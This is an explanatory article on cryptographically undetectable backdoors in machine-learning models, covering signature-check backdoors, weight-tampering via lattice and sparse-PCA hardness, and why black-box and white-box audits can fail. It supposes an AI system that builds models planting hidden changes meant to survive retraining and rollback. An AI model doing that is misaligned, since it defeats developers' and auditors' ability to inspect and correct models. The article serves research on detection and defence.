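# Could an AI system hide permanent changes in a model with cryptography?

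## What would it mean to entrench a hidden change in a model?

A backdoor is a planted change that makes a machine-learning model behave differently on inputs its planter can produce, and normally otherwise. Researchers have long studied backdoors by hiding them in their own models, mostly by trial and error, according to Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) took a mathematical approach, proving that some models can carry a backdoor that no efficient test will find, provided that certain problems used in cryptography are as hard as most experts believe.

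To be entrenched, a hidden change would also have to survive further training, and people would have to be unable to go back to a clean copy of the model. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

### Weights, training and checkpoints

Most current models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences another. The architecture is the arrangement of units and connections. The weights usually start out random. A training algorithm goes through a large collection of examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model's outputs match the right answers. The standard method is gradient descent, which shifts each weight slightly in whichever direction reduces the error. Developers save the weights at intervals, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint. Replacing the current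 model with an earlier checkpoint is called a rollback.

Nobody writes the rules that a trained model follows, so an engineer can print out every weight and still not know how the model will respond to an untested input. In ordinary software, a reviewer can often find a planted flaw by reading the source code. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, warns that organisations may be unable to audit a model's weights in the same way.

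### The bank's loan classifier

Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the danger with a bank that pays an outside company, "Snoogle", to train a loan classifier. The classifier takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and outputs "approve" or "deny". The bank does not fully trust Snoogle, so it keeps back some of its data and checks how often the classifier gets those cases right. This makes it hard for Snoogle to lie about the classifier's accuracy.

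But the score is an average over typical applications, so it is almost no guide to rare ones. If one ordinary application in a trillion happens to set off some hidden behaviour, a test on 10,000 held-out applications has about one chance in a hundred million of including such a case. But Snoogle can set it off on purpose by altering an application, for instance in the last few digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves it. It can sell this "profile-cleaning" to customers.

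An application altered in this way is called a trigger, and the secret Snoogle needs to alter it is called the backdoor key. Goldwasser and colleagues formally describe a backdoor as a pair of efficient algorithms. *Backdoor* replaces the honest training procedure and returns a model and a key. *Activate* takes an input x and the key, and returns an input x′, within a fixed small distance of x, on which the model gives the opposite answer.

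Classifiers have weak spots even when nobody plants them. *Backdoors in ML Models*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu, 2026), gives a geometric reason. If inputs consist of n independent yes-or-no features and a classifier is wrong on just 1% of inputs, changing on the order of √n features is enough to turn almost any input into one that the classifier gets wrong. With 10,000 features, that means roughly a hundred changes. A backdoor is more useful to its owner because it requires far fewer changes, works on every input, and lets the owner find the changes with a key instead of a search.

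Snoogle could plant the backdoor through the training data, the random numbers used in training, the training algorithm or the finished model, according to Vaikuntanathan and colleagues. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) also lists tampering with checkpoints in the supply chain. The planter could therefore be an outside supplier. It could also be an insider at the organisation that trains the model, or an AI system that helps build models and can write training code or change stored weights. The mathematics is the same for all of them because it depends only on what the planter controls.

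### What a proof of undetectability establishes

Cryptographers state undetectability as a guessing game. Somebody makes a model, by either the honest procedure or the backdoored one, and gives it to an auditor, meaning anyone who examines a model to decide whether someone has tampered with it. The auditor runs a test, which cryptographers call a distinguisher, and the test answers "tampered" or "honest". Its advantage is the gap between two probabilities:

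advantage = | Pr[answer "tampered" on a backdoored model] − Pr[answer "tampered" on an honest model] |

A test that labels 52% of backdoored models and 48% of honest ones "tampered" has an advantage of 0.04. If the auditor is equally likely to get either kind of model, the test is right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A test that labels every model "tampered" catches every backdoor but has an advantage of zero, because it also flags every honest model.

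A proof limits the advantage of every test in a class, including tests nobody has invented yet. For computational undetectability, the class is all tests that run in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, the security parameter, which measures the size of the problem. For example, doubling n makes a test that takes n³ steps eight times as long. A test that takes 2ⁿ steps is outside the class. Its length doubles each time n grows by 1, so it soon becomes too long for any computer to run.

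The ceiling must be negligible, meaning that as n grows it eventually drops below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every other fraction of that form. Wichs and Kiffer (2017), in *Computationally secure cryptography*, count 1/n² as too large and 1/2ⁿ as small enough. At n = 100, these are one in ten thousand and about one in 10³⁰. The requirement is this strict because an auditor may be able to repeat a test on freshly made models. A feasible number of repeats would turn an advantage of 1/n² into near-certainty but leave an advantage of 1/2ⁿ useless.

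Nobody knows how to prove limits like this unconditionally, so the proofs rely on a hardness assumption, which is an unproved but well-tested belief that no efficient algorithm solves a given problem. One very mild assumption is that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Other assumptions are about a specific problem, such as finding short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers already rely on the hardness of lattice problems for encryption that should withstand quantum computers.

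The argument then runs by contradiction. If some efficient test could detect the backdoor, the proof shows how to convert that test into an efficient algorithm for the hard problem. So if no such algorithm exists, neither does the test. The guarantee therefore depends on the assumption that no such algorithm exists. It also describes only what happens as n grows, so it does not establish how difficult a backdoor would be to detect in a particular model of a given size.

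Statistical undetectability removes the limit on the auditor's computing power. Honest and backdoored models must have nearly the same probability distribution, so that even an auditor with unlimited time can barely tell them apart. The difference between the two distributions is measured by their statistical distance, or total variation distance, which equals the largest advantage any test can achieve in telling them apart.

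Two distributions can be statistically far apart even when no efficient test can distinguish them. A pseudorandom generator, for example, is a program that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that looks random. If it stretches 128 bits to 256, it can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings. Someone with unlimited time could list them all and recognise the generator's output almost without fail, but every efficient test has only a negligible advantage. *TD1 correction*, a set of worked exercises, shows that, in general, once the output is more than one bit longer than the seed, its statistical distance from true randomness exceeds one half.

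Even specialists confuse statistical and computational undetectability. Vassilev and colleagues describe the 2022 backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues as "information-theoretically undetectable", which means statistically undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues proved only computational undetectability, so an efficient algorithm for the underlying problem could expose their backdoors.

A statistical result now exists for a restricted family of networks. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) considers networks whose first layer compresses n input numbers into m. The distance between the paper's honest and backdoored models shrinks roughly in line with √(m/n). If n is ten thousand times m, that distance is about 1%, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This is not negligible in the cryptographers' sense, and the paper describes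 an efficient test that achieves an advantage of about that size. The guarantee holds against every auditor, however powerful, but it allows each one a small advantage.

### What the auditor can look at

An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to a model and see its outputs. An auditor with white-box access has the full description of the model, including its architecture and every weight. Security researchers often use these terms for an attacker's access, but in the work on undetectable backdoors they describe the access of the person looking for the backdoor.

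Quanta Magazine illustrates the two levels with two kinds of customer. A company with no machine-learning staff hands over its data, accepts the model it gets back and tests it on new cases, which is a black-box audit. A company that knows which architecture and training procedure it wants, and lacks only the computers to train the model, can examine the finished weights closely.

White-box undetectability is a stronger guarantee than black-box undetectability. Anyone who has the weights can also run the model, so if no efficient white-box test can detect a backdoor, no efficient black-box test can either. But a backdoor that is impossible to find by querying the model may still be obvious to someone who inspects the weights.

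### Undetectable compared with what?

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as undetectable relative to a stated honest training algorithm, *Train*, if the backdoored models are indistinguishable from the ones that *Train* produces. How much a theorem matters in practice therefore depends on how closely its version of *Train* resembles what developers do.

Their own white-box results concern networks with a single hidden layer, whose first-layer weights come from a known random distribution. The auditor therefore knows what honest weights should look like, and the proof shows that no efficient test can distinguish the planted weights from honest ones. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) objects that a pre-trained model has no such baseline, because its weights are fixed and nobody can write down a formula for their distribution.

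The honest models used as a baseline can also be unusual. Some later constructions use program obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that its workings are unreadable. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that in these constructions, even the honest models must contain obfuscated circuits. An auditor who found such a circuit in a model that should have come from ordinary training would have good reason to ask questions, even if they couldn't tell whether it hid a backdoor.

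Under the definition, the auditor also has only a single model of unknown origin. Someone with a trusted copy of the same file can compare the two and find any edit to the weights, however good the cryptography behind it.

### Four separate properties

An entrenched backdoor, in the full sense of the word, would need all of the following.

| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Undetectable | An auditor with the stated kind of access cannot tell the tampered model from an honest one noticeably better than by guessing |
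| Non-replicable | Seeing triggers does not enable anyone without the backdoor key to make new ones |
| Persistent | The backdoor still works after further training |
| Resistant to rollback | People cannot replace the model with a checkpoint from before the change |

Proving that a backdoor has one of these properties does not prove that it has the others, as the two main constructions in the 2022 paper show. Goldwasser and colleagues build the first from digital signatures. It is non-replicable and can be made persistent, but they prove it undetectable only to black-box auditors, and someone who reads the weights may well find the added machinery. The second tampers with the random numbers used in training and is white-box undetectable, but it is very easy to copy. Every trigger is the original input plus the key, so anyone who sees an application before and after "cleaning" can subtract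 the original to get the key and use it on any other application. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether this backdoor can survive further training.

Non-replicability protects the planter's exclusive use of the backdoor more than it protects the backdoor's secrecy. A bank that obtained ten cleaned applications and their originals could not make an eleventh cleaned application, but it would have ten pairs of nearly identical applications with opposite answers, which is strong evidence that something is wrong. The proofs of undetectability assume the auditor has never seen a trigger, and each use of the backdoor risks revealing one.

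Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, also distinguishes between the tasks a defender might attempt. Reconstructing the rule that decides which inputs are triggers is different from noticing that a backdoor exists, finding a single trigger, or removing the behaviour without identifying the rule. Even if one of these tasks is proven infeasible, the others may still be feasible.

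Unlike the other properties, resistance to rollback depends on things outside the weights, namely who controls the stored checkpoints, when the change was made, and whether anyone has a reason to go back. Even a backdoor that no test can detect goes out of use once someone restores a checkpoint that predates it. But if whoever planted it tampered with the random numbers at the very start of training, no checkpoint from that run predates the change, and getting a clean copy would require a new run.

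## Can a change be hidden from someone who can only query the model?

Suppose the bank tests Snoogle's classifier only by submitting applications and reading the decisions. It may never find a sign of a backdoor, no matter how many applications it submits or how cleverly it chooses them. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for every efficient auditor with black-box access. Their proof relies on digital signatures, a standard tool for showing that a message comes from its supposed sender.

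### Digital signatures

A software company attaches a digital signature to an update so that customers' computers can tell the update from a fake. The company first generates two linked keys. It keeps the signing key secret and uses it to compute a signature for a message, in this case the update. It publishes the verification key, which lets anyone check whether a signature fits a message. The signature depends on the message, so copying it onto a different message does not work.

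The backdoor needs a signature scheme that is strongly unforgeable. This means that no efficient algorithm without the signing key can forge a signature, except with negligible probability, even if it can first request signatures on messages of its choice, picking each one after seeing the earlier results. A forgery is any valid pair of message and signature that the algorithm has not already received, so a new signature on an old message counts.

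In 1988, Goldwasser and two colleagues developed the first digital signature scheme with a rigorous security proof, according to Quanta Magazine. Cryptographers have since shown how to build signatures from any one-way function.

### A classifier that checks for signatures

Goldwasser and colleagues start with a simpler design that uses a secret pattern of n bits. The altered classifier computes n bits from each input and compares them with the pattern. If they all match, it gives the answer the planter wants, and otherwise it gives its ordinary answer. An input chosen without knowledge of the pattern matches with probability 2⁻ⁿ, but the planter can make any input match with a few small changes. However, anyone who collects enough matching inputs can work out the pattern and use it too.

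A signature removes this drawback. The altered classifier treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature on it:

backdoored model(x) = the planter's chosen answer, if x contains a valid signature; the original model's answer, otherwise

To turn an input into a trigger, the planter signs the message part with the backdoor key and writes the signature into the other part. The model contains only the verification key, so stealing the model doesn't give someone the key needed to make triggers.

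The theorem is that if one-way functions exist, every training procedure admits a backdoor that is both black-box undetectable and non-replicable. It covers classifiers of any kind because the backdoor's check runs alongside the original model and leaves it unchanged. The planter does not need the training data. Bogdanov and colleagues call the existence of one-way functions the minimal cryptographic assumption, so it would be hard to reject the theorem's premise and still trust ordinary encryption.

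### Why testing does not find the backdoor

Suppose a random input passes the check with probability p = 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 2.9 × 10⁻³⁹. The chance that at least one of m random inputs passes is 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ, which is very close to m × p when m × p is small. For 10¹⁵ queries, this gives

10¹⁵ × 2.9 × 10⁻³⁹ ≈ 3 × 10⁻²⁴

or about one chance in 340 billion trillion. At a billion queries a second, the test would take eleven and a half days. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the number of random queries needed to find a trigger with probability 1 − η as ln(1/η)/p. For an even chance of success, that is about 2.4 × 10³⁸ queries, which at the same speed would take more than 500 billion times the age of the universe.

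With the secret-pattern design, using each answer to choose the next query does not help an auditor. A failed query returns the model's ordinary answer, which rules out one pattern but gives no hint of how close the guess was. After 10¹⁵ failures, the auditor has eliminated at most 10¹⁵ of the 2¹²⁸ possible patterns. Srivastava proves a similar limit for triggers that a random hash function scatters among the inputs. The probability that m queries find a trigger is at most m × p, even if the auditor adapts each query to the earlier answers.

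For signatures, the proof relies on unforgeability rather than counting, because valid signatures have a mathematical structure that an auditor might exploit. The original and backdoored models give the same answer to every input that lacks a valid signature, so the auditor sees no difference until it submits an input that has one.

Now suppose that some efficient test could tell the two models apart. A forger who has only the verification key could run that test and answer its queries with the original model. The forger could also check each query for a valid signature, since checking requires only the verification key. To succeed, the test must at some point submit an input with a valid signature, and the forger can take that signature as a forgery. In terms of the auditor's advantage:

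advantage ≤ Pr[some query contains a valid signature] ≤ a negligible amount

This argument applies to any method of choosing queries, so searching around a suspicious input does no better than random sampling.

A hidden backdoor is a problem for anyone who wants to certify that a model is robust, meaning that small changes to an input never flip its answer. Even if a training method produced perfectly robust classifiers, someone could add a signature check to one of them, and almost every input would then have some small change that flips the answer. No efficient black-box test could distinguish this classifier from the robust one.

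### Why seeing triggers does not help to make new ones

Non-replicability concerns an observer who has seen the backdoor in use. Goldwasser and colleagues define it by comparing two attackers, each of whom has the full model and tries to find two similar inputs that get different answers. One attacker can also ask the planter to turn chosen inputs into triggers, but can't submit any of those triggers as its answer. The backdoor is non-replicable if this extra help raises the chance of success by at most a negligible amount.

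The definition compares attackers because small changes to an input can already flip an ordinary classifier's answer. In their lecture notes, Vaikuntanathan and colleagues use a simpler definition, which requires that nobody without the key can find any such change. A typical classifier would fail that requirement even without a backdoor.

The proof shows that an attacker who has no real triggers can imitate one who does. They replace the verification key in their copy of the model with one whose signing key they know, and can then make as many triggers for that copy as they like. Suppose an attack using these triggers finds a new pair of similar inputs with different answers. Unless the attack has forged a signature, the pair must come from a weakness in the underlying classifier, so it also works on the model with the planter's key. Real triggers therefore give an attacker no useful extra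 information.

### Limits of the theorem

The theorem does not cover an auditor who reads the model, and Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the signature check from such a reader. Hiding it would require an additional technique, such as program obfuscation. *LoRo-Mark* (2026), which presents a watermarking scheme for AI agents, incorrectly credits the signature backdoor with white-box undetectability. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that property only for their separate constructions that tamper with the random numbers used in training.

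Even an auditor who has the weights and finds the signature check cannot trigger it, because the weights contain the verification key but making a trigger requires the signing key. The auditor could show that the model contains an unexplained signature check, but could not set it off to demonstrate what it does.

The backdoor also does nothing until the model receives a trigger with its signature intact. The keyholder can prepare triggers in advance and pass them to others, but the backdoored model cannot make them from the verification key it contains.

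The input must also have room for a signature. Ed25519, a widely used scheme, produces 512-bit signatures, which take about 155 decimal digits to write. That is far too long for the last few digits of a loan amount, though images have much more room. The bank example therefore works better as an illustration than as a practical case.

Finally, the planter must be able to alter the model itself. Kaneko shows that an attacker who can only add mislabelled training examples cannot install a check this hard for others to reconstruct. Whether a signature check survives further training is a separate question.

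### Signature backdoors in image classifiers

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built a working version for images. Their system places a signature checker beside an ordinary neural network. A trigger is an image with a message and signature hidden in its pixels, and it looks the same as the original to the human eye. If the signature is valid, the checker replaces the network's answer with a wrong one.

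They tested the system on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, and ImageNet, which has larger pictures in a thousand categories. They also applied the same idea to three protective uses. A watermark lets an owner prove that a model is theirs, authentication restricts a model to authorised users, and leak tracking identifies whose copy was leaked.

| Use | What the percentage measures | Valid signature or key (CIFAR-10 / ImageNet) | Invalid or wrong one (CIFAR-10 / ImageNet) |
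|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Correct answers on altered images | 0.80% / 1.03% | 92.29% / 80.11% |
| Watermark | Agreement with the owner's secret labels | 100% / 100% | 14% / 0% |
| Authentication | Correct answers | 92.26% / 80.11% | 9.91% / 0.09% |
| Leak tracking | Agreement with one user's secret labels | 100% / 100% | 10.04% / 0.10% on average |

The attacked model gave almost no correct answers when an image carried a valid signature, but it was as accurate as a clean model if the hidden data was even one pixel out of place. These results show that the mechanism works, but they do not test whether an auditor could find it, so the claim that an auditor could not still rests on the proof. Ngo and colleagues also call the attack impossible to prevent, which does not follow from its being undetectable. Because the trigger fails when one pixel is out of place, it might also fail if the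 model's owner routinely altered incoming images.

The check was also slow. With Dilithium2, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, extracting the hidden data from an ImageNet picture took up to 25.8 times as long as ordinary classification by the smallest network tested. The published design runs this step on every image, so a customer who knew how fast the network should be might notice the delay. The theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes an auditor who sees outputs but not response times.

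A working backdoor also depends on the particular signature scheme it uses, which may have undiscovered weaknesses, whereas the theorem needs only some one-way function to exist. Spektrum's *Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model found an unexpected weakness in HAWK, a proposed signature scheme meant to resist attacks by quantum computers. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the US post-quantum standards.

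One of those standards is ML-DSA, the successor to Dilithium. According to The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026), Claude models found a quantum algorithm that weakens long-term confidence in the type of lattice problem behind ML-DSA. A group of 21 cryptographers saw no practical threat, since using the algorithm against ML-DSA would take far more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already impractical. If a signature scheme failed, anyone who could read the verification key in a backdoored model might be able to forge triggers. The proof would no longer rule out detection by a black-box auditor, but the auditor would still have to work without seeing the key.

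In the protective uses, the model's owner holds the secret instead. For authentication, a user without a valid key gets answers no better than random guesses. To test leak tracking, Ngo and colleagues simulated 100 users, each with their own copy of the model and their own secret labels for a set of test images. Each copy's answers matched 100% of its own user's labels, but at most 23% of any other user's labels on CIFAR-10 and 2% on ImageNet.

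The watermark is less secure than its perfect score suggests. Ngo and colleagues consider a thief who obtains the model through malware or an insider, and such a thief would have the files as well as query access. Their proof that the watermark survives any change to the classifier assumes that the separate signature checker stays in place, but a thief who found the checker could remove it. Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that their protections require black-box access, and that the watermark does not stop someone from training a new model on the old one's outputs.

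## Can a change be hidden from someone who can read every weight?

A signature check stands out to anyone who reads the weights, because ordinary training does not produce one. To hide a change from such a reader, the planter needs altered weights that look just like those from honest training. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that this is possible for two kinds of small network whose weights are partly random even when trained honestly. The planter runs the normal training algorithm on unaltered data and tampers only with the random numbers.

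The auditor in the proof can inspect the architecture, every weight, the training data and even the random numbers used in training, but has no efficient way to tell whether the planter drew those numbers honestly. The backdoored model would also pass if a customer demanded proof that the supplier ran the right algorithm on the right data, unless the customer checked where the random numbers came from.

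### Hiding a direction in random weights

The first construction uses random Fourier features, a machine-learning method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. The network has one hidden layer. Its first-layer weights come from a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, and training never changes them. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a random shift and takes a cosine. Training sets only the output weights, which combine the cosines into a score, and the sign of the score is the model's answer:

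h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ · cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) )

Here x is the input, gᵢ holds the random weights of hidden unit i, ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the weighted sum, bᵢ is the random shift and wᵢ is the trained output weight.

The backdoor works because shifting a cosine's input by half a cycle flips the cosine's sign. The planter draws the first-layer weights so that adding the backdoor key to any input shifts every unit by about half a cycle. Every term in the sum then changes sign, so the score does too, and the model gives the opposite answer.

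Vaikuntanathan and colleagues call the altered distribution a "Gaussian pancake". The weights of each hidden unit define a point in a space with one dimension per input. Without tampering, these points form a round cloud. The planter's points lie close to evenly spaced parallel sheets, at right angles to a secret direction. Someone who looked at the cloud edge-on would see the layers at once, but it looks round from almost any other angle, and with thousands of dimensions there are far too many angles to try.

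The trigger can also take far fewer changes than reaching a natural weak spot, which takes roughly √d changes in a classifier with d inputs. The trigger designed by Goldwasser and colleagues takes only about d^ε changes, where ε can be any fixed number above zero. For a million inputs and ε = 1/4, that is about 32 changes instead of 1,000, ignoring constant factors.

### Continuous learning with errors

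To find the pancakes, an auditor would have to solve a problem called continuous learning with errors. The solver gets a long list of random points, each paired with a number between 0 and 1, and must decide whether the numbers are purely random or depend on the points. In the second case, each number is the fractional part of a sum: the distance its point lies along a single secret direction, multiplied by a scaling factor, plus a small random error.

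Joan Bruna, Oded Regev and two colleagues proved that this is at least as hard as finding approximately short vectors in arbitrary lattices. A test that caught typical backdoored networks could therefore be used to find such vectors in even the hardest lattices, so the planter does not have to hope that a particular network happens to be a hard case.

Many existing detection methods are spectral, meaning they look for a direction in which the data varies unusually. Goldwasser and colleagues explain that such a method would have to break lattice-based cryptography to find this backdoor. Earlier work on closely related problems also gives evidence that several broad families of algorithms, including spectral ones, would fail.

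### Sparse PCA and planted cliques

The second 2022 construction also has one hidden layer with random first-layer weights. It uses ReLU units, which pass positive sums through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Here the planter gives the weights slightly more spread along one secret direction, which involves only a few of the inputs. A trigger raises the network's output by moving the input along that direction.

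Principal component analysis, or PCA, is a standard method for finding the direction in which data varies most. In the sparse PCA problem, somebody has a limited sample of points with d coordinates and must decide between two explanations:

- the points come from a round Gaussian cloud, N(0, I)
- the points come from a cloud stretched along a secret direction v, N(0, I + θvvᵀ), where only k of the d entries of v differ from zero and θ sets the size of the stretch

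If the stretch is small enough, ordinary PCA misses it, because a limited sample from a round cloud will look just as stretched in some direction by chance. An auditor with unlimited time could examine every set of k coordinates, but with d = 1,000 and k = 30 there are about 2.4 × 10⁵⁷ of them.

The belief that sparse PCA is hard rests on the same belief about another problem, planted clique. At a party with n guests, a coin toss decides whether each pair of guests know each other. Someone may then have picked k guests and introduced them all to one another. The problem is to tell, from the full list of who knows whom, whether this happened. Among a million guests, chance produces groups of mutual acquaintances no larger than a few dozen, so finding a group of 100 would be conclusive evidence that someone planted it. But researchers widely believe that no efficient algorithm can detect planted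 groups much smaller than √n, which is 1,000 here.

The resulting guarantee is weaker than cryptographers usually want. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) points out that the auditor's advantage shrinks towards zero as the network grows, but not fast enough to count as negligible.

### Weaknesses of the 2022 backdoors

Quanta Magazine describes the focus on relatively simple models as a trade-off for the work's mathematical rigour. In *Backdoors in ML*, another set of MIT lecture notes, Alam and Saalmann (2026) say that white-box planting works "for a limited class of models". Modern networks have many layers, and developers usually train all of them. Training changes the random starting weights, and the 2022 proofs do not cover the changed weights. Later constructions based on program obfuscation cover more kinds of model, but they are far from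 practical.

An observer can also recover the key to either backdoor by comparing one trigger with the original input. For the lattice version, Bogdanov and colleagues, who credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with the observation, report that someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model go wrong) at least as strong as the ones the key provides. This does not make the backdoor easier to detect, but the planter gains little from it because a skilled outsider can do as much without the key.

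### Deep networks with a frozen first layer

Ankur Moitra, a machine-learning researcher at MIT, told Quanta Magazine that he hoped the 2022 paper would be a stepping stone to deeper and more complicated models. Bogdanov and colleagues took such a step in a paper published at the ICML conference in 2026. Their networks can have many layers, and their backdoor is statistically undetectable. In return, the networks must meet three constraints:

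- The first layer is a random Gaussian matrix that turns n input numbers into a smaller number m, and training never changes it. Engineers sometimes use such matrices to shrink data, because they roughly preserve the distances between inputs.
- The later layers neither stretch nor squash distances too much. Mathematicians call this property bi-Lipschitz.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a fixed range, like the brightness of a pixel on a scale from 0 to 255.

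The second constraint excludes most ordinary classifiers. A network that sorts pictures into ten categories has to reduce its data to ten numbers at the end, and a layer that does this shrinks some distances to zero. Bogdanov and colleagues need the constraint to ensure that any weakness an outsider finds is in the first layer, where their cryptographic argument applies.

The key, z, is a list of n entries, each either +1 or −1. The planter draws the first-layer matrix A in such a way that A maps z almost to zero. Adding z to any input x then makes almost no difference to what the first layer passes on:

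A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax

The later layers receive nearly the same numbers for both inputs, so they return nearly the same output. Two different inputs with nearly the same output are called a collision.

If inputs could be any real numbers, collisions would be easy to find. The matrix A has more columns than rows, so ordinary linear algebra quickly gives nonzero inputs that A maps exactly to zero. Requiring inputs to be small whole numbers makes finding collisions a hard problem related to lattices.

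The backdoor leaves so little trace because honest networks have collisions too. There are 2ⁿ possible keys, and an honest random matrix almost certainly maps some of them very close to zero. Nobody knows which ones, and no efficient algorithm can find them if the lattice assumption holds. The planter only has to make sure they know one such key, which doesn't require adding a new kind of weakness.

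### What the bounds guarantee

Bogdanov and colleagues prove two bounds. The first limits the statistical distance between honest and backdoored networks. The second concerns the strength of the backdoor, which compares outsiders with the keyholder. It is the smallest output gap that an efficient outsider can achieve between two inputs, divided by the largest gap that the keyholder ever gets. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the bounds are:

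distance ≤ √(m/n)

strength ≥ 2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · β)

The factor β measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances.

Suppose the first layer compresses n = 1,000,000 inputs to m = 10,000 numbers. Then √(m/n) = 0.1, so the distance is around 10% and an auditor could be right about 55% of the time. Dividing 2^(n/m) = 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10³⁰ by √(nm) = 100,000 gives a strength of about 1.3 × 10²⁵, before dividing by β. The gap between the two outputs would therefore be at least ten trillion trillion times smaller for the keyholder than for anyone else.

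The omitted factors can change these estimates a lot. The logarithmic factor alone roughly doubles the distance bound, to 21%, and the theorem does not specify the constant.

In the paper's efficient test for the backdoor, the auditor squares every weight in the first layer and adds up the results. For an honest layer of this size, the total is about 10 billion and typically varies by about 141,000 from one network to the next. Planting the key lowers the total by only about 10,000, so the difference is easy to miss. The test has an advantage of about 0.028, which means it is right 51.4% of the time.

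In deep networks, β can grow too large for the strength guarantee to be useful. The theorem covers leaky ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and multiply negative ones by a small factor, often 0.01. With that factor, each layer multiplies β by 100 in the worst case. After 13 layers, β can reach 10²⁶, which brings the guaranteed strength below 1 even if the weights themselves cause no distortion. The backdoor might still work well in such a network, but the theorem would no longer show that it gives the planter an advantage over outsiders.

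### Collisions are a limited kind of control

The key lets its owner take one input and produce a different one that the model treats in nearly the same way. It does not let the owner choose the model's output, so Snoogle could not use this backdoor in a loan model to turn "deny" into "approve". The backdoor could still do harm in a system that compares images, for example by causing a false match. Bogdanov and colleagues leave open whether a planter could get stronger control.

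The key is also as easy to copy as the keys to the 2022 white-box backdoors. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest a benign use in which this matters less. A developer could prove that they had trained a model by revealing z, and anyone could check the claim with two queries. To prove it repeatedly, the developer could use a zero-knowledge proof, which would show that they know z without revealing it.

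In their small experiments, they trained a network on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 pictures of clothing, to turn each picture into a list of numbers that represents its content. A simple classifier that used these lists was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models, so networks that meet the three constraints can still learn something useful. But the first layer compressed only 784 inputs to 256, which makes √(m/n) about 0.57, and the distance bound guarantees very little at that ratio.

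Bogdanov and colleagues also planted keys in single random layers with 100 inputs and used three algorithms to search for rival collisions. The planted collisions were more than a hundred million times closer to exact than the best the algorithms found. However, the planted collisions were so close to exact that the proof of statistical undetectability no longer applied. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no efficient test would find such a backdoor, but they have not proved it.

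### Pre-trained image classifiers

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* deals with the common case where people download a model that somebody else trained. Such models have no natural baseline for comparison, so the paper defines a "clean" model as an honestly trained image classifier with random noise added to some of the weights in its last layers. The backdoored version has the same kind of noise plus a faint pattern along secret sparse directions. Telling the two versions apart is at least as hard as sparse PCA.

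A trigger is an image with a faint pattern added to make the model choose a particular class. The experiments covered nine configurations, pairing three network designs with three image datasets: CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). The table shows how often triggers succeeded, with the change in accuracy on ordinary images in brackets.

| Pictures | Small convolutional network | ResNet-18 | Vision transformer |
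|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.5% (−6.1 points) | 93.5% (−8.5 points) | 99.6% (−0.2 points) |
| SVHN | 75.5% (−5.9 points) | 80.4% (−9.1 points) | 95.5% (−1.4 points) |
| GTSRB | 75.0% (−7.9 points) | 60.8% (−7.0 points) | 70.8% (−0.4 points) |

The success rate above 93% highlighted in the paper's summary applies only to CIFAR-10. The summary gives the accuracy loss as 1.5 to 8.5 points, but the detailed results range from 0.2 to 9.1. Success rates on traffic signs varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 24 to 29 points.

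The loss of accuracy weakens the claim that the backdoor is undetectable. Adding noise alone lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points, so the "clean" ResNet-18 averaged 94.3% accuracy on SVHN, while the backdoored version averaged 85.2%. An auditor who knew the original's accuracy could often tell the two apart just by measuring accuracy, which is an efficient test. The theorem limits such tests only as the layers become very wide, so it does not rule out detection in this particular network.

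The paper also reports that three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12 when tested on ten backdoored and ten noise-added models per configuration. With so few models, chance alone would often produce values of 0.1 or 0.2. One detector reached 0.5 in two configurations but did no better than chance in others.

### An auditor with the original weights

An auditor with a trusted copy of the original classifier can see that some weights have changed. Subtracting the original weights leaves either pure noise or noise with a hidden pattern. Telling which is still hard, because the theorem's proof holds even when the auditor knows the original.

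But the auditor may not need to decide. An honest supplier has no obvious reason to add noise to a finished model, so an unexplained change of this kind is reason enough to reject the model. Eggen and colleagues raise the related objection that models with added noise are not a naturally occurring distribution.

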